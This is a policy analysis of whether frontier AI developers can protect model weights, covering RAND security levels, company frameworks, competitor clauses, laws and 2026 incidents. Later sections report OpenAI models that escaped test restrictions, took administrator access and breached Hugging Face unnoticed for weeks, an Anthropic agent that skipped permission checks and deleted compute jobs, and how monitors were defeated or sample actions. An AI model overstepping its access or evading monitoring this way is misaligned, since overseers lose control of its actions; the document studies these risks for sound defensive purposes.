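How much time that gave the company depends on the pace of progress. Anthropic estimated rates for 2018 to 2024 at which training compute and algorithms together improved about 11.8-fold a year (4.2 × 2.8). At that pace, a sixfold increase would take just under nine months (log 6 ÷ log 11.8 ≈ 0.73 years). This is about the time RAND allows for SL3, but probably too short for SL4. If progress were twice as fast, the buffer would last less than four and a half months.

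The buffer was also hard to use. In October 2024, Anthropic admitted that its tests in one area hadn't been designed to establish the buffer, and that its techniques couldn't predict one with confidence. It had relied on observation and rough predictions. Anthropic thought this posed little risk while capabilities improved smoothly, but thought it might need quantitative predictions later.

By version 2.2, Anthropic had a more practical system, in which it fully retested a model after a fourfold increase in effective compute or after six months of improvements made outside the main training run. It also informally forecast how much further training would improve the model before the next tests. If a model was just below a threshold, the Responsible Scaling Officer could limit further training until the ASL-3 safeguards were ready.

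Anthropic added an easier milestone for research automation, which was whether a model could do a wide range of two- to eight-hour software tasks on its own. If it couldn't, Anthropic considered both research thresholds ruled out. Anthropic aimed to meet the ASL-3 Security Standard, or be close to it, by the time a model reached the milestone. This was useful for dealing with late detection because it tied a security goal to an ability that is much easier to test than automated research. But the goal was only ASL-3, and Anthropic had no similar milestone for ASL-4.

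Version 3.4 has neither a buffer nor a rule that security must be ready first. Instead, Anthropic relies on dated goals in its Roadmap and on regular Risk Reports. The reports also cover some models that only its staff can use, including at least any that do large-scale, fully autonomous research. If Anthropic finds that an internal model poses significantly greater research or misalignment risks than those it has already analysed publicly, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. Outsiders may therefore learn about a dangerous internal model sooner than under the old policy, but Anthropic doesn't have to protect the weights better as a result.

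### Claude Opus 4 and the precedent of May 2025

The best example of acting before a threshold is known to have been crossed is Anthropic's decision to apply ASL-3 protections to Claude Opus 4, explained in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). The threshold concerned a model's ability to help people who have basic technical training with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, not AI research.

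Anthropic had released its previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, under ASL-2 because the model was far enough below this threshold. But the model had improved on some weapons-related tests, and Anthropic expected later models to come close to the threshold. After that launch, Anthropic decided to apply stronger protections to its next, most advanced model, whether or not it had established that the model needed them. It wanted the protections ready before they were required, and it wanted to start finding and fixing their faults.

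Opus 4 did clearly better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet on some of the tests, and some outside testers said it behaved differently from any model they had tried. Anthropic still couldn't tell whether the model had crossed the threshold. As a precaution, it released Opus 4 under ASL-3 in May 2025 while it continued testing, and said it might go back to ASL-2 if the results allowed. It released the less capable Claude Sonnet 4 under ASL-2 at the same time.

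Anthropic had added more than 100 security controls. Employees who needed access to the weights had to use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and their access expired automatically. The company also blocked unapproved software on staff devices and limited how fast data could leave the systems holding the weights. Such a limit works because the files are so large. A one-terabyte file takes about 28 hours to copy at 10 megabytes per second, but almost four months at 100 kilobytes per second.

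Anthropic described its limits on outgoing data as preliminary. It expected them eventually to be low enough to make it very difficult to copy the weights unnoticed, which implies that they weren't yet. It still had to reduce the number of exceptions to its controls, and it said its first implementation would "almost certainly not be perfect". These gaps support its decision to start early, because if it had waited for proof that a model had crossed the threshold, it would have been fixing them while it had a model it knew to be dangerous.

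Anthropic could move quickly partly because it had prepared. In October 2024, seven months earlier, it had published a plan for ASL-3 security and said that many of the measures were already in place. It also had a written standard to work towards.

Anthropic had no such standard for ASL-4. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that Anthropic had promised in 2023 to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. The reply doesn't address the practical problem. Anthropic could activate ASL-3 early because it had already defined that standard, but it couldn't have done the same with ASL-4 for a model that might have dramatically accelerated AI research.

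Similar uncertainty soon affected the research thresholds. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't reached AI R&D-4, but said that ruling the threshold out was becoming "increasingly difficult". It had already noted this in the system cards for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. To avoid relying only on its own judgement, it had promised at the launch of Opus 4.5 to write a sabotage risk report for each clearly more capable frontier model. It published the Opus 4.6 report with the February announcement.

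The report was a precaution like the one in May 2025, since crossing AI R&D-4 would have required a similar analysis of misalignment. AI R&D-4 required only ASL-3 security, which Anthropic already had, so the report didn't show whether the company would strengthen weight security early. The harder decision would have been whether to prepare ASL-4 security before a model reached AI R&D-5, but Anthropic replaced the whole system two weeks after the report.

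### When work on SL4 would have had to begin

A developer that wants to have protection ready in time can work backwards:

latest start date = forecast crossing date − build time − margin for forecast error

RAND gives no build time for SL4, but its figures for the neighbouring levels suggest a range. SL4 includes everything in SL3, so it should take at least 12 months, the upper end of RAND's estimate for SL3. It should take less than the five years Nevo and colleagues gave as an example for SL5. Three years is a guess between the two. In May 2026, Anthropic doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, which suggests that one year is too optimistic, at least for research systems.

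Anthropic considers automated research plausible as soon as early 2027. The Foundation for American Innovation predicts that leading laboratories will have effective workforces in the tens of thousands within a year or two, which suggests 2027 or 2028. The table adds 2031 as an assumed date for people who expect slower progress, and uses a one-year margin throughout.

| Forecast crossing date | Start date if SL4 takes 1 year | If it takes 3 years | If it takes 5 years |
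|---|---|---|---|
| January 2027 | January 2025 | January 2023 | January 2021 |
| January 2028 | January 2026 | January 2024 | January 2022 |
| January 2031 | January 2029 | January 2027 | January 2025 |

Four of the nine start dates fall before May 2024, when RAND published its definition of SL4. If automated research arrives in 2027 or 2028, a developer that hadn't begun by January 2026 is too late, even with the shortest build time. A developer that doesn't expect it until 2031 has more time, but would still have to begin by the start of 2027 if SL4 takes three years.

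The one-year margin is also an assumption. A developer could set the margin by deciding how much risk of being late it would accept. Suppose it thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a model will automate research by January 2028 and a 10 percent chance by January 2027. If it planned to have security in place by January 2028, with no margin, it would have a 50 percent chance of being late even if the work finished on schedule. A one-year margin would reduce that to 10 percent. It would need a longer margin if the work might also overrun.

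A longer margin slows research more if the forecast date is too early. If the developer had SL4 running by January 2027 but the model arrived in January 2029, the developer would have worked under the restrictions for two years unnecessarily. At the 13 percent slowdown used above, it would lose about three months of progress. It could avoid most of that loss by finishing the facilities on time but leaving the restrictions off until a model was close to the threshold.

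Meeting the SL5 Task Force's goal of a six-month installation would also help. If a developer could install SL4 that quickly, it could wait until July 2026 to start preparing for a model expected in January 2028, again with a one-year margin. But a six-month installation would first require years of work on designs, hardware and suppliers.

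## Whether one developer's security helps if others do not match it

A developer that reaches SL4 on time may still see the same capability leak from a rival with weaker security. Google writes in version 3.1 of its framework that its recommended security levels will be effective only if the entire frontier AI field applies them, and will be "of limited social utility if not". This statement is in the section on misuse, but a footnote extends it to the research thresholds, so it covers both SL3 and SL4. Google repeats the point where it discusses SL4, which it says "must be taken on by the frontier AI field as a whole".

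In version 2.0 of its framework, the first version to use RAND's levels, Google warned that its own adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. Version 3.1 no longer contains that warning, but Google can now pass its own test with security that merely matches other companies', which has a similar effect.

No developer has promised to meet SL4 regardless of what others do. Anthropic came closest when it recommended roughly that level to the industry, but it doesn't promise to meet it if others don't.

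### How much one developer can do alone

Suppose, for illustration, that four developers hold equally capable models, that each has a 30 percent chance of having its weights stolen in a given year, and that strong security cuts a developer's chance to 5 percent. If the thefts are independent and no developer has strong security, the chance of at least one theft that year is 1 − 0.7^4, or 76 percent.

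| Developers with strong security | Chance of at least one theft | Gain from the last one to join |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | – |
| One | 67% | 9 points |
| Two | 56% | 12 points |
| Three | 40% | 16 points |
| All four | 19% | 21 points |

The first of the four developers to act makes a quarter of the total effort and achieves only about 15 percent of the total benefit, so "limited social utility" is a fair description. But Google's claim that the levels work only if the entire field applies them is too strong, because three of the four developers together achieve more than 60 percent of the benefit.

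If only one developer has such a model, its security effort cuts the chance of a theft from 30 to 5 percent, a reduction of 25 points. Google's appeal is therefore most convincing when rivals are level, and it becomes less convincing as one company's lead grows. If one developer has such a model six months before the other three, its security reduces the chance of a theft over the first year from 59 to 44 percent, or 15 points.

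If Anthropic's November announcement reflects a real lead over Google, Anthropic's security matters more now than Google's appeal implies, though the two companies' thresholds aren't directly comparable.

The gains in the table also affect what kind of agreement would work. Suppose each developer would adopt strong security if doing so cut the overall chance of a theft by at least 15 points. No developer would go first, because that would cut the chance by only 9 points, but the fourth would join the other three, because that would cut it by 21. In this case, promises would be enough if everyone believed them, because no developer would want to drop out after all four had joined.

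If each developer instead wanted at least 30 points, promises wouldn't hold. All four would prefer a joint agreement, which is worth 57 points, to no agreement. But once the others had adopted strong security, each would do better by secretly dropping out. A regulator would have to penalize dropping out enough to deter it. Which case is closer to reality depends on how much SL4 slows research, and there is little evidence about that.

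The model leaves out several factors, some of which make one developer's security more valuable. In the model, four thefts do no more harm than one. If different thieves each did separate harm, a developer that secured its weights would prevent the harm from an average of 0.25 thefts a year, whatever its rivals did. Security also protects a developer's own lead and trade secrets, so the developer has reasons to invest in it even if society gains little.

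Other factors omitted from the estimate make the developer's effort less valuable. A thief who gives up on a well-protected company can spend more on the others. If that raised each of the other companies' risk of theft from 30 to 33 percent, the chance of at least one theft would be 71 percent instead of 67, and the first developer's contribution to reducing that chance would shrink by almost half. Developers may also depend on the same suppliers, so one flaw could expose several of them at once. And if any of the four published its weights, the others' security would no longer keep that capability from anyone.

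The model also gives every developer equal weight, although a developer's weight should depend on who the thief is. The Chinese government has little need to steal from Chinese companies that it can direct. To guard against theft by that government, it is mainly the American companies with better AI models than China's that have to match Google's security, and they are a much smaller group to coordinate than the whole field.

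One company's security might also change what its rivals do. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes a "Race to the Top" in which good practices spread through competition. He says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and that after a few have done so, those companies almost always become more interested in it. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi, a critic of this strategy, calls the recruiting effect a "cool dynamic" but considers Anthropic's idea of the top "woefully inadequate".

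The mechanism probably works less well for weight security than for most safety practices. Recruits can't easily see how well a company protects its weights, and they may dislike working with isolated networks and access rules. Companies can copy one another's published designs, but a rival that adopts one still loses research time.

### The competitor clauses

All three companies let their safeguards depend in some way on what other developers do, but the clauses that allow this differ in whether they could lower security across the industry.

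Google's framework is the loosest on this question. Google can accept its security as adequate because it matches that of comparable models, but the framework doesn't specify whether that means the best-protected of those models, the average or the worst. Google can also adjust a recommended security level if its model isn't meaningfully more capable than publicly available models with weaker security. The framework doesn't require Google to announce either decision or to stay ahead of the company it compares itself with.

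If every developer adopted Google's clause, it would not force any of them to lower or raise their security. Two companies that both had SL2 protection for an automated researcher could each truthfully say that it matched the other. The clause would therefore allow the whole field to stay where it is, even though Google asks all developers to move to SL4 together.

OpenAI has much stricter conditions. It may lower the safeguards it requires only if it can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has released a High or Critical system without comparable ones. It must then also:

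- judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
- acknowledge the change publicly
- stay more protective than the other developer, and share information to prove it.

OpenAI says the last condition is meant to avoid a race to the bottom, and it would partly work. If every developer followed the rule, none could have weaker protections than its weakest rival. But they could all lower theirs to just above that level, so one careless company outside the arrangement could still set the standard for everyone.

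For weight security, the condition about overall risk should rarely be met. Suppose a rival has a 30 percent chance of having its weights stolen and OpenAI has a 5 percent chance. The chance of at least one theft is then 33.5 percent. If OpenAI let its own chance rise to 25 percent, it would still be better protected than its rival, but the chance of at least one theft would rise to 47.5 percent, which is a meaningful increase on any ordinary reading. The condition is easy to meet only when a comparable model has already leaked or its developer has published the weights.

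It would also be hard for OpenAI to confirm what a rival does. In its November 2026 post on limits for superintelligence, OpenAI wrote that it increasingly makes consequential safety decisions "without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards". That weakens any future claim by OpenAI that it has rigorously confirmed a rival's weight security is worse. Proving that its own security is better would also be awkward, because the details needed to convince a rival might help an attacker.

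Anthropic puts its commitments in an appendix to version 3.4 of its policy. They apply mainly to models that cross its research threshold.

| Situation | What Anthropic commits to |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, along the lines of its industry recommendations, and delay development and deployment until it has one or loses its significant lead |
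| It has strong evidence that all competitors with such models, or about to have them, can make that argument | Match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, with delays if necessary |
| It has strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better protection that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

Anthropic's commitment for when it has a clear lead is the closest it comes to binding itself to a RAND level, since the industry recommendations call for roughly SL4. In the four-developer model, its commitments to delay also cover the two cases where its own security helps most. The gain is 25 points when Anthropic alone has the AI model and 21 points when the other three developers are already well protected.

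The appendix omits what may be the most likely situation, in which several companies are equally advanced and at least one is careless. If two of Anthropic's three rivals had strong security and the third didn't, Anthropic's own effort would still be worth 16 points. But Anthropic would not be committed to a delay, because that commitment applies only if all relevant competitors are safe. Anthropic does say it would strongly consider pausing in cases the appendix doesn't cover.

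The commitment that applies when Anthropic has a clear lead also ends when it loses that lead. If a rival caught up, Anthropic could therefore end a delay, even if the rival's weights were poorly protected. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in and will have to use its judgement.

None of these commitments lets Anthropic reduce its security. Competitors' weak security could still affect Anthropic's through its Risk Reports, where it can argue that its models add little to the danger other companies' models already pose. If Anthropic relies on that argument while the industry's overall risk is high, it must compare its protections with its competitors' and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. These disclosures make the decision more visible but don't specify how much protection a model needs.

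Anthropic makes an exception for members of a credible safety regime, who need not treat one another as threats. This exception could lower security everywhere. If the regime included the most capable states, the remaining attackers might be mostly criminals, and SL3 could be enough.

The reasoning is that weights stolen by a member of the regime would still be under strict safeguards, so the theft would be less likely to cause a catastrophe. But a member could later leave the regime and keep the weights. By then, other developers would have dismantled, or never built, defences that take years to build. It would be safer to treat other members as harmless only if leaving the regime took longer than building those defences.

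### What the laws require

The European Union's Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI (2025) is the closest thing to a common standard. Companies can sign it to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have done so. Signatories promise to define a security goal that names the attackers they intend to stop, which must include insiders and outsiders who don't work for a state. This roughly matches the aim of RAND's SL3. The third draft, from March 2025, set SL3 as the minimum, but the final text doesn't mention any RAND level.

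The Code sets a shared minimum for the three companies, but that minimum is well below SL4, and each company writes its own goal. Regulators see more of the documents companies write under the Code than the public does, which may be why OpenAI still doesn't name any attackers in its public frameworks. Meta declined to sign the Code when it was published.

The Code also has something like a competitor clause, which exempts a model from the security commitment if it is less capable than a model whose weights anyone can download. That is reasonable, since a thief would gain little by stealing the weaker model. But it also lets a single company remove the duty for many others by publishing the weights of a strong model.

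California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights against unauthorised changes or transfers by insiders and outsiders. The law doesn't set a minimum level of security. It can penalise a company for breaking its own framework, but a competitor clause is part of that framework, so a company that lowers its security under the clause probably hasn't broken the framework. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, similarly relies on published frameworks and incident reports.

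Under SB 53, a developer has to report a theft of weights as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. This is a serious gap for research automation, because a thief might first spend months quietly using the model for research, and other developers would learn nothing about how the thief got in.

In June 2026, a proposal for US law by Anthropic (2026), called the *Advanced AI Framework*, would close that gap by making any unauthorised exfiltration of a covered model's weights reportable within 15 days. It would apply to developers that train models with more than 10^25 computing operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. They would have to:

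- maintain a security programme for weights, training systems and internal processes that can withstand outsiders and insiders
- give a government agency detailed documentation of it on request
- test their defences regularly, and tell the agency what kinds of problem they found and whether they had fixed them.

Outside evaluators with sensitive access would also need suitable security. Otherwise, a developer that let more people inspect its models would give thieves more targets.

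Anthropic asks legislators for security "scaled to the consequences of compromise", without naming a RAND level. It could have suggested roughly SL4, the level it had named for automated research in its own policy four months earlier. Leaving the level out makes the law easier to update, but each developer could then judge the consequences for itself.

The proposed penalties are also weakest for security. Developers would face civil fines for missing evaluations, frameworks and incident reports, and the proposal separately prohibits false statements. A model could be blocked for missing documents, inadequate outside evaluation, or a finding that it is too dangerous as deployed. Poor weight security is not grounds for either a fine or a block, so a developer could honestly describe a mediocre security programme and face little pressure to improve it.

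### Voluntary agreements and the proposals of autumn 2026

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI in 2023, would be an obvious place for developers to agree on a security level. OpenAI names the Forum as a source of feedback on risks, and Google lists the Forum's technical reports among the work that informed its own framework. Neither company gives the Forum any role in setting a security level or checking whether members meet it.

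The White House accord of 29 September 2026 has more political weight. The Associated Press, in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026), reported that the companies had agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. An auditor could check weight security, but only against whatever standard the company had chosen. The accord is also voluntary. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), Amodei welcomed it but argued that one company backing out of its voluntary commitments would be enough to endanger the public. The four-developer model partly supports his argument, because the chance of at least one theft rises from 19 to 40 percent if one of four well-protected companies drops out.

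All the competitor clauses would work better if companies could verify one another's security. In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called for AI companies to slow down so that safety work could keep up. He proposed giving outside evaluators the same access as employees, so they could check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company follows the practices it claims (The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*). Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. *Anthropic CEO calls for slower AI model development amid rising risks* (Das, 2026) reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought the general direction was right.

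Such evaluators could tell rivals that a company meets SL4 without revealing how. That would supply the "strong evidence" Anthropic's appendix requires and the confirmation OpenAI's clause requires. But so far, the known assignments of OpenAI's embedded assessors don't include testing whether someone could steal the weights.

Amodei's second step was that companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. He acknowledged that some of this coordination would be legally difficult and need government support. An agreement on a shared security level is probably easier to defend under competition law than an agreement to slow down, because it doesn't directly restrict what the companies sell. It could still be challenged if it shut out smaller developers that couldn't afford to comply.

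OpenAI's proposal of 30 November addresses the same collective problem. It came eight days after an essay by OpenAI's chief scientist, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). OpenAI says its September pause in training came "at a real competitive cost", and it wants shared standards so that cautious companies aren't at a disadvantage. It also wants the standards to minimise opportunities for misuse by third parties, who could include thieves, but the post doesn't mention weight security. InfoCom notes that OpenAI doesn't say how the limits would be enforced or what governments would do. Outsiders can't verify the capability scores OpenAI published as a first step, because they come from the company's internal code.

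Amodei published his own outline for legislation the same day. The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026) quotes him asking for "strong security to protect model weights and algorithmic secrets", alongside tighter export controls on chips. Under one of his five principles, as InfoCom describes it, the authorities could block a model's training or use if its capabilities passed certain limits without a matching improvement in safety and security. Such a law could require every American developer to reach SL4 before using an automated researcher.

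Another of the principles, a waiting period, makes weight security more urgent. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that developers might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using powerful new models to build successors. A thief wouldn't observe the waiting period, so a state that copied a model's weights on the first day could use it for research two or three months before the company that trained it. Any common limit on speed therefore needs a common security standard, or it will favour whoever steals from the companies that obey it.

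Anthropic has also delayed training by six weeks without any matching promise from Google or OpenAI. InfoCom reports that the delay was partly meant to strengthen the protection of the weights, and The National adds that Amodei would extend it if security or safety progress was unsatisfactory by January. The delay is evidence against the idea that a company has too much to lose by acting alone, but six weeks is a much smaller sacrifice than the permanent restrictions of SL4.

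A binding standard would take longer. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects federal law to become more likely in January 2027, when the Democrats take control of both houses of Congress, though the White House may still resist. Some legislators want to go much further than Amodei and ban AI that exceeds human control. If Congress adopts something like his outline, it will also have to decide who sets the security level for each capability limit, because neither Amodei's five principles nor Anthropic's June proposal specifies this.

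## What is known about the security actually in place

Companies' frameworks give only their security targets, so outsiders learn about actual protection mostly from risk reports and security failures. None of the three companies appears to have publicly claimed that its systems meet a particular RAND level. In August 2026, Anthropic admitted that it couldn't yet defend its weights against well-equipped state attackers, the kind SL4 addresses. In November, it announced that it had met the research threshold for which it recommends roughly SL4.

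### What Anthropic has disclosed

In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic describes its security programme against attackers who don't work for a state and lists ten notable controls. Several date from the launch of ASL-3 in May 2025, including limits on outgoing data and approval by a second person. Others make stolen passwords less useful. For instance, staff with privileged cloud accounts must log in again every hour, and systems reject sensitive operations from unapproved network locations even if the user has valid credentials.

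The list looks like a mixture of RAND's SL2 and SL3 measures, but the programme still does not cover the state attackers and well-placed insiders that the ASL-3 standard excluded in 2025. Anthropic's actual defences could have been stronger than the standard required, but they probably weren't strong enough to stop these attackers, because the Risk Report says that would take investments "beyond what we've currently achieved". By that account, Anthropic met neither the goal of SL3, which covers insiders with legitimate access, nor the goal of SL4.

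Little had changed by August, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the next report. Anthropic still excluded both groups and added that no frontier developer could stop them. That claim is stronger evidence about Anthropic than about its rivals, whose systems Anthropic can't inspect. The August report lists the same ten controls as the February one. Anthropic may have made improvements it didn't list, but it redacted caveats on six of the ten controls without saying which six. Outsiders therefore know that most of the controls have some limitation, but not how serious it is.

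### What Google and OpenAI have disclosed

Google's framework doesn't record which of its example measures protect the Gemini models today, or what the company learned from test attacks on its own systems. Google designs its own AI chips and runs its own data centres, so it depends less on outside cloud providers, whose uneven security Anthropic names as a growing problem. That is a reason to expect good security at Google, but it doesn't show what level of security Google has reached.

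OpenAI has published a list of controls in its governance framework. However, some experts doubted whether the required safeguards against misaligned models were in place when OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, in July 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...*).

When OpenAI faced the same complaint in February over an earlier model, it replied that the rule applied only to models able to work alone for long periods. Tyler Johnson, who runs the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Nolan that the July models clearly could. OpenAI didn't answer Nolan's specific questions about whether the models were Critical. Outsiders also can't confirm whether OpenAI meets the framework's security standard, though this dispute isn't about weight security.

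### Whether weights were exposed in July 2026

During the July incident, OpenAI's models also compromised parts of the company's own research infrastructure. They gained administrator access to part of its cloud systems and obtained credentials for several internal systems, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) states that the events didn't affect customer data, product functionality or availability. It reports no theft of weights, but it doesn't say whether the models could have reached any. This matters because a model with administrator access and a route to the internet has much of what it would need to copy itself out.

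According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company had locked down the weights of the model family involved by 23 July, but found and shut down one more version on 29 July. It moved the family's weights to restricted storage, deleted the copies in their original research locations and began replacing the encryption keys. These are sensible ways to stop anyone from running a misbehaving model, so they don't imply that somebody had stolen the weights.

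OpenAI appears not to have kept the weights of this internal prototype as RAND recommends. RAND lists tracking every copy as an SL2 measure and central storage as an SL3 measure, but OpenAI had copies in ordinary research locations and took six extra days to find one version. It may have stored its released models more carefully.

Detection was also slow. OpenAI's models first got unauthorised internet access on 26 May, and an internal team noticed some of this activity at the time. On 27 June, staff who investigated an alert advised that the test could continue. OpenAI began to uncover the full extent on 19 July, 54 days after the first breach of the restrictions.

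A delay like that would weaken any limit on outgoing data. If an intruder could copy weights continuously for 54 days, the company would have to hold the transfer below about 214 kilobytes per second to keep a one-terabyte file from leaving. The models' internet access in July wasn't continuous, and it didn't necessarily lead to a place that held weights, but in any intrusion, a limit protects the file only if somebody notices the copying before it finishes.

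OpenAI says the monitoring it has since deployed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, but OpenAI improved the monitors using what it learned from that incident, so they might do worse on an unfamiliar attack. The monitors read the reasoning of OpenAI's own models. According to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses*, a newer system also inspects a model's internal activity at every token. Neither method covers a human thief, or an AI agent that a thief runs on other computers.

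### Other incidents

In April 2026, a few contractors at data-labelling companies obtained a key that let them use Anthropic models outside their assigned work. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that they had access to Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models, for about two weeks. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip and cut off their access the same day. It could do so because the contractors never had the model's weights, and it couldn't have cut off access to a stolen copy.

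ai.rud.is describes a more worrying case for weight theft. An Anthropic employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources, outside the company's logging and automated monitoring. A second agent, started by the first, deleted a large number of computing jobs, and the damage was how Anthropic found out. Anthropic thinks the agent made a mistake but has no record to check. Copying a file does no such damage, so a theft could have gone unnoticed unless another control, such as a limit on outgoing data, had caught it. Anthropic has since added controls that would very likely have prevented the agents from skipping permission checks, though its monitoring still doesn't cover all use of sensitive clusters.

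Where its monitoring runs, Anthropic checks 25 percent of the high-impact actions that common coding agents take, but only 0.2 percent of most other internal traffic in which models use tools. If an agent took ten suspicious actions and Anthropic sampled each independently, the chance of checking at least one would be 94 percent at the higher rate (1 − 0.75^10) and 2 percent at the lower rate (1 − 0.998^10).

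A company can also believe a control is on when it is off. Anthropic activated ASL-3 in May 2025, but from that month until April 2026, traffic from its human feedback contractors ran without the filters that block biological misuse. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the logs of what they flagged. These filters protect against misuse rather than theft, but a control on weights could fail unnoticed in the same way.

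Outside testers can introduce weaknesses too. Claude models broke into real computer systems in three cases, which Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes to a misconfigured test environment run by another company. SecurityWeek reports that Meta had similar incidents, and that all of them involved tests by the security company Irregular. If a developer gives outside assessors copies of its weights, as OpenAI may do in some cases, a mistake by the assessors could expose the weights directly.

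None of the Anthropic incidents involved a reported theft of weights. As with earlier years, the lack of a report is only weak evidence that nobody has stolen any.

### What an independent check would examine

An auditor would first need a list of every copy of the weights, including backups and versions saved during training, and of every person, program and supplier with access to them. The auditor could then check months of logs for exceptions to the written rules. Anthropic says it has tried to align its programme broadly with SOC 2 Type 2, which covers how controls worked over a period as well as how they were designed. As with OpenAI's audits, a good result wouldn't show which attackers the controls could stop.

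To test the security actually in place, an auditor would have to stage attacks from the positions of an outsider, an employee with ordinary access, an employee who works with weights, a compromised supplier, and a model running inside the company. The useful results are how far each attack got, how long the company took to notice, and whether the attacker could have copied the weights out before anyone responded.

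Even good tests give limited assurance. Suppose an auditor wants to be 95 percent confident that an attacker has less than a 20 percent chance of success. RAND used that 20 percent cut-off for each route when it sorted its measures. The auditor needs 14 test attacks, all of which must fail, because 0.8^14 is about 0.04. The table multiplies RAND's budget limits by 14.

| Attacker class | RAND's maximum budget for one operation | Cost of 14 full-scale tests |
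|---|---|---|
| OC3 | $1 million | $14 million |
| OC4 | $10 million | $140 million |
| OC5 | $1 billion | $14 billion |

A frontier developer could afford such a test for OC3. For OC4, each test would also occupy 100 people for a year, and no private tester has a state's legal powers or years of prepared access. An auditor could test parts of an SL4 system separately, such as the hardware limit on outgoing data, but would have to judge how well the whole system would resist a state. Any claim to meet SL4 will therefore rest partly on judgement, which is a good reason for someone other than the developer to assess it.

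### What outsiders checked in 2026

The public reviews of 2026 mostly covered subjects other than security. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examined Anthropic's February argument that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low, and found that the report didn't adequately support it. This shows that outside reviewers can disagree with a developer, but METR assessed an argument about what the models might do, not whether someone could steal them.

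METR received an unredacted version of Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 for its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). The report has an appendix on weight security, so METR had access to a fuller description of the controls than the public does. However, a description is much weaker evidence of whether the controls work than an attempt to defeat them.

The closest thing to such an attempt was a test of Anthropic's internal monitoring. According to ai.rud.is, a METR employee spent three weeks in February and March trying to defeat the monitoring and found several new weaknesses, only some of which Anthropic had fixed by August. The test covered one layer of security that might catch a model copying its own weights, and it would be of little use in judging the defenses against an outside intruder.

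OpenAI (2026) reported in updates to its first post on the July incident that the security company CrowdStrike had helped to validate the findings, and that METR and Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, had studied the models' behaviour. CrowdStrike's work is more relevant to security, but it covered a single intrusion after the fact. The assessors who have since begun work inside OpenAI are not publicly known to have been asked to test for weight theft.

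Companies may commission better tests in private. In October 2024 Anthropic planned to hire outside experts to simulate sophisticated attacks, including insider attacks, and to plant fake model weights as bait for intruders. The weight security appendix of its February 2026 Risk Report gives no results from such tests.

Since April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has had the power to request an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers. Thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that the trust didn't use this power for the August report and recommends that it do so next time. Reviewers who could see the six redacted caveats could at least tell the public whether those caveats undermine the controls.

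### Why the same security protects less over time

Nevo's warning that AI would empower attackers with few resources now has some evidence behind it. Business Standard's *OpenAI models carry out hack in hours that may usually take weeks* cites unnamed people familiar with the July attack, who said it would typically take a talented hacker a couple of weeks. By OpenAI's account, its models went from running commands on a single Hugging Face system to administrator access across several clusters in under 13 hours. In elapsed time, that is about 26 times faster than a hacker taking two weeks. The comparison overstates the models' advantage somewhat, because it leaves out several days of preparation and a large computing bill.

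RAND's OC2 attacker is one skilled person working for several weeks with a $10,000 budget. If AI agents could do that work in a day, and the budget covered the computing, the attacker could make 28 attempts in four weeks. Against a system that stops 95 percent of independent attempts, there would be a 76 percent chance that at least one succeeded (1 − 0.95^28). The company could no longer expect the same defences to meet the SL2 goal.

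Thieves may soon have such agents. Experts told Axios that open-source models would be able to repeat the attack within months (*OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot*, 2026). Matt Suiche, an engineer at an AI security company, told Satter that his company's agents already achieved similar results without the latest models (*OpenAI says AI models went rogue during testing*, 2026), though the company benefits if people believe this.

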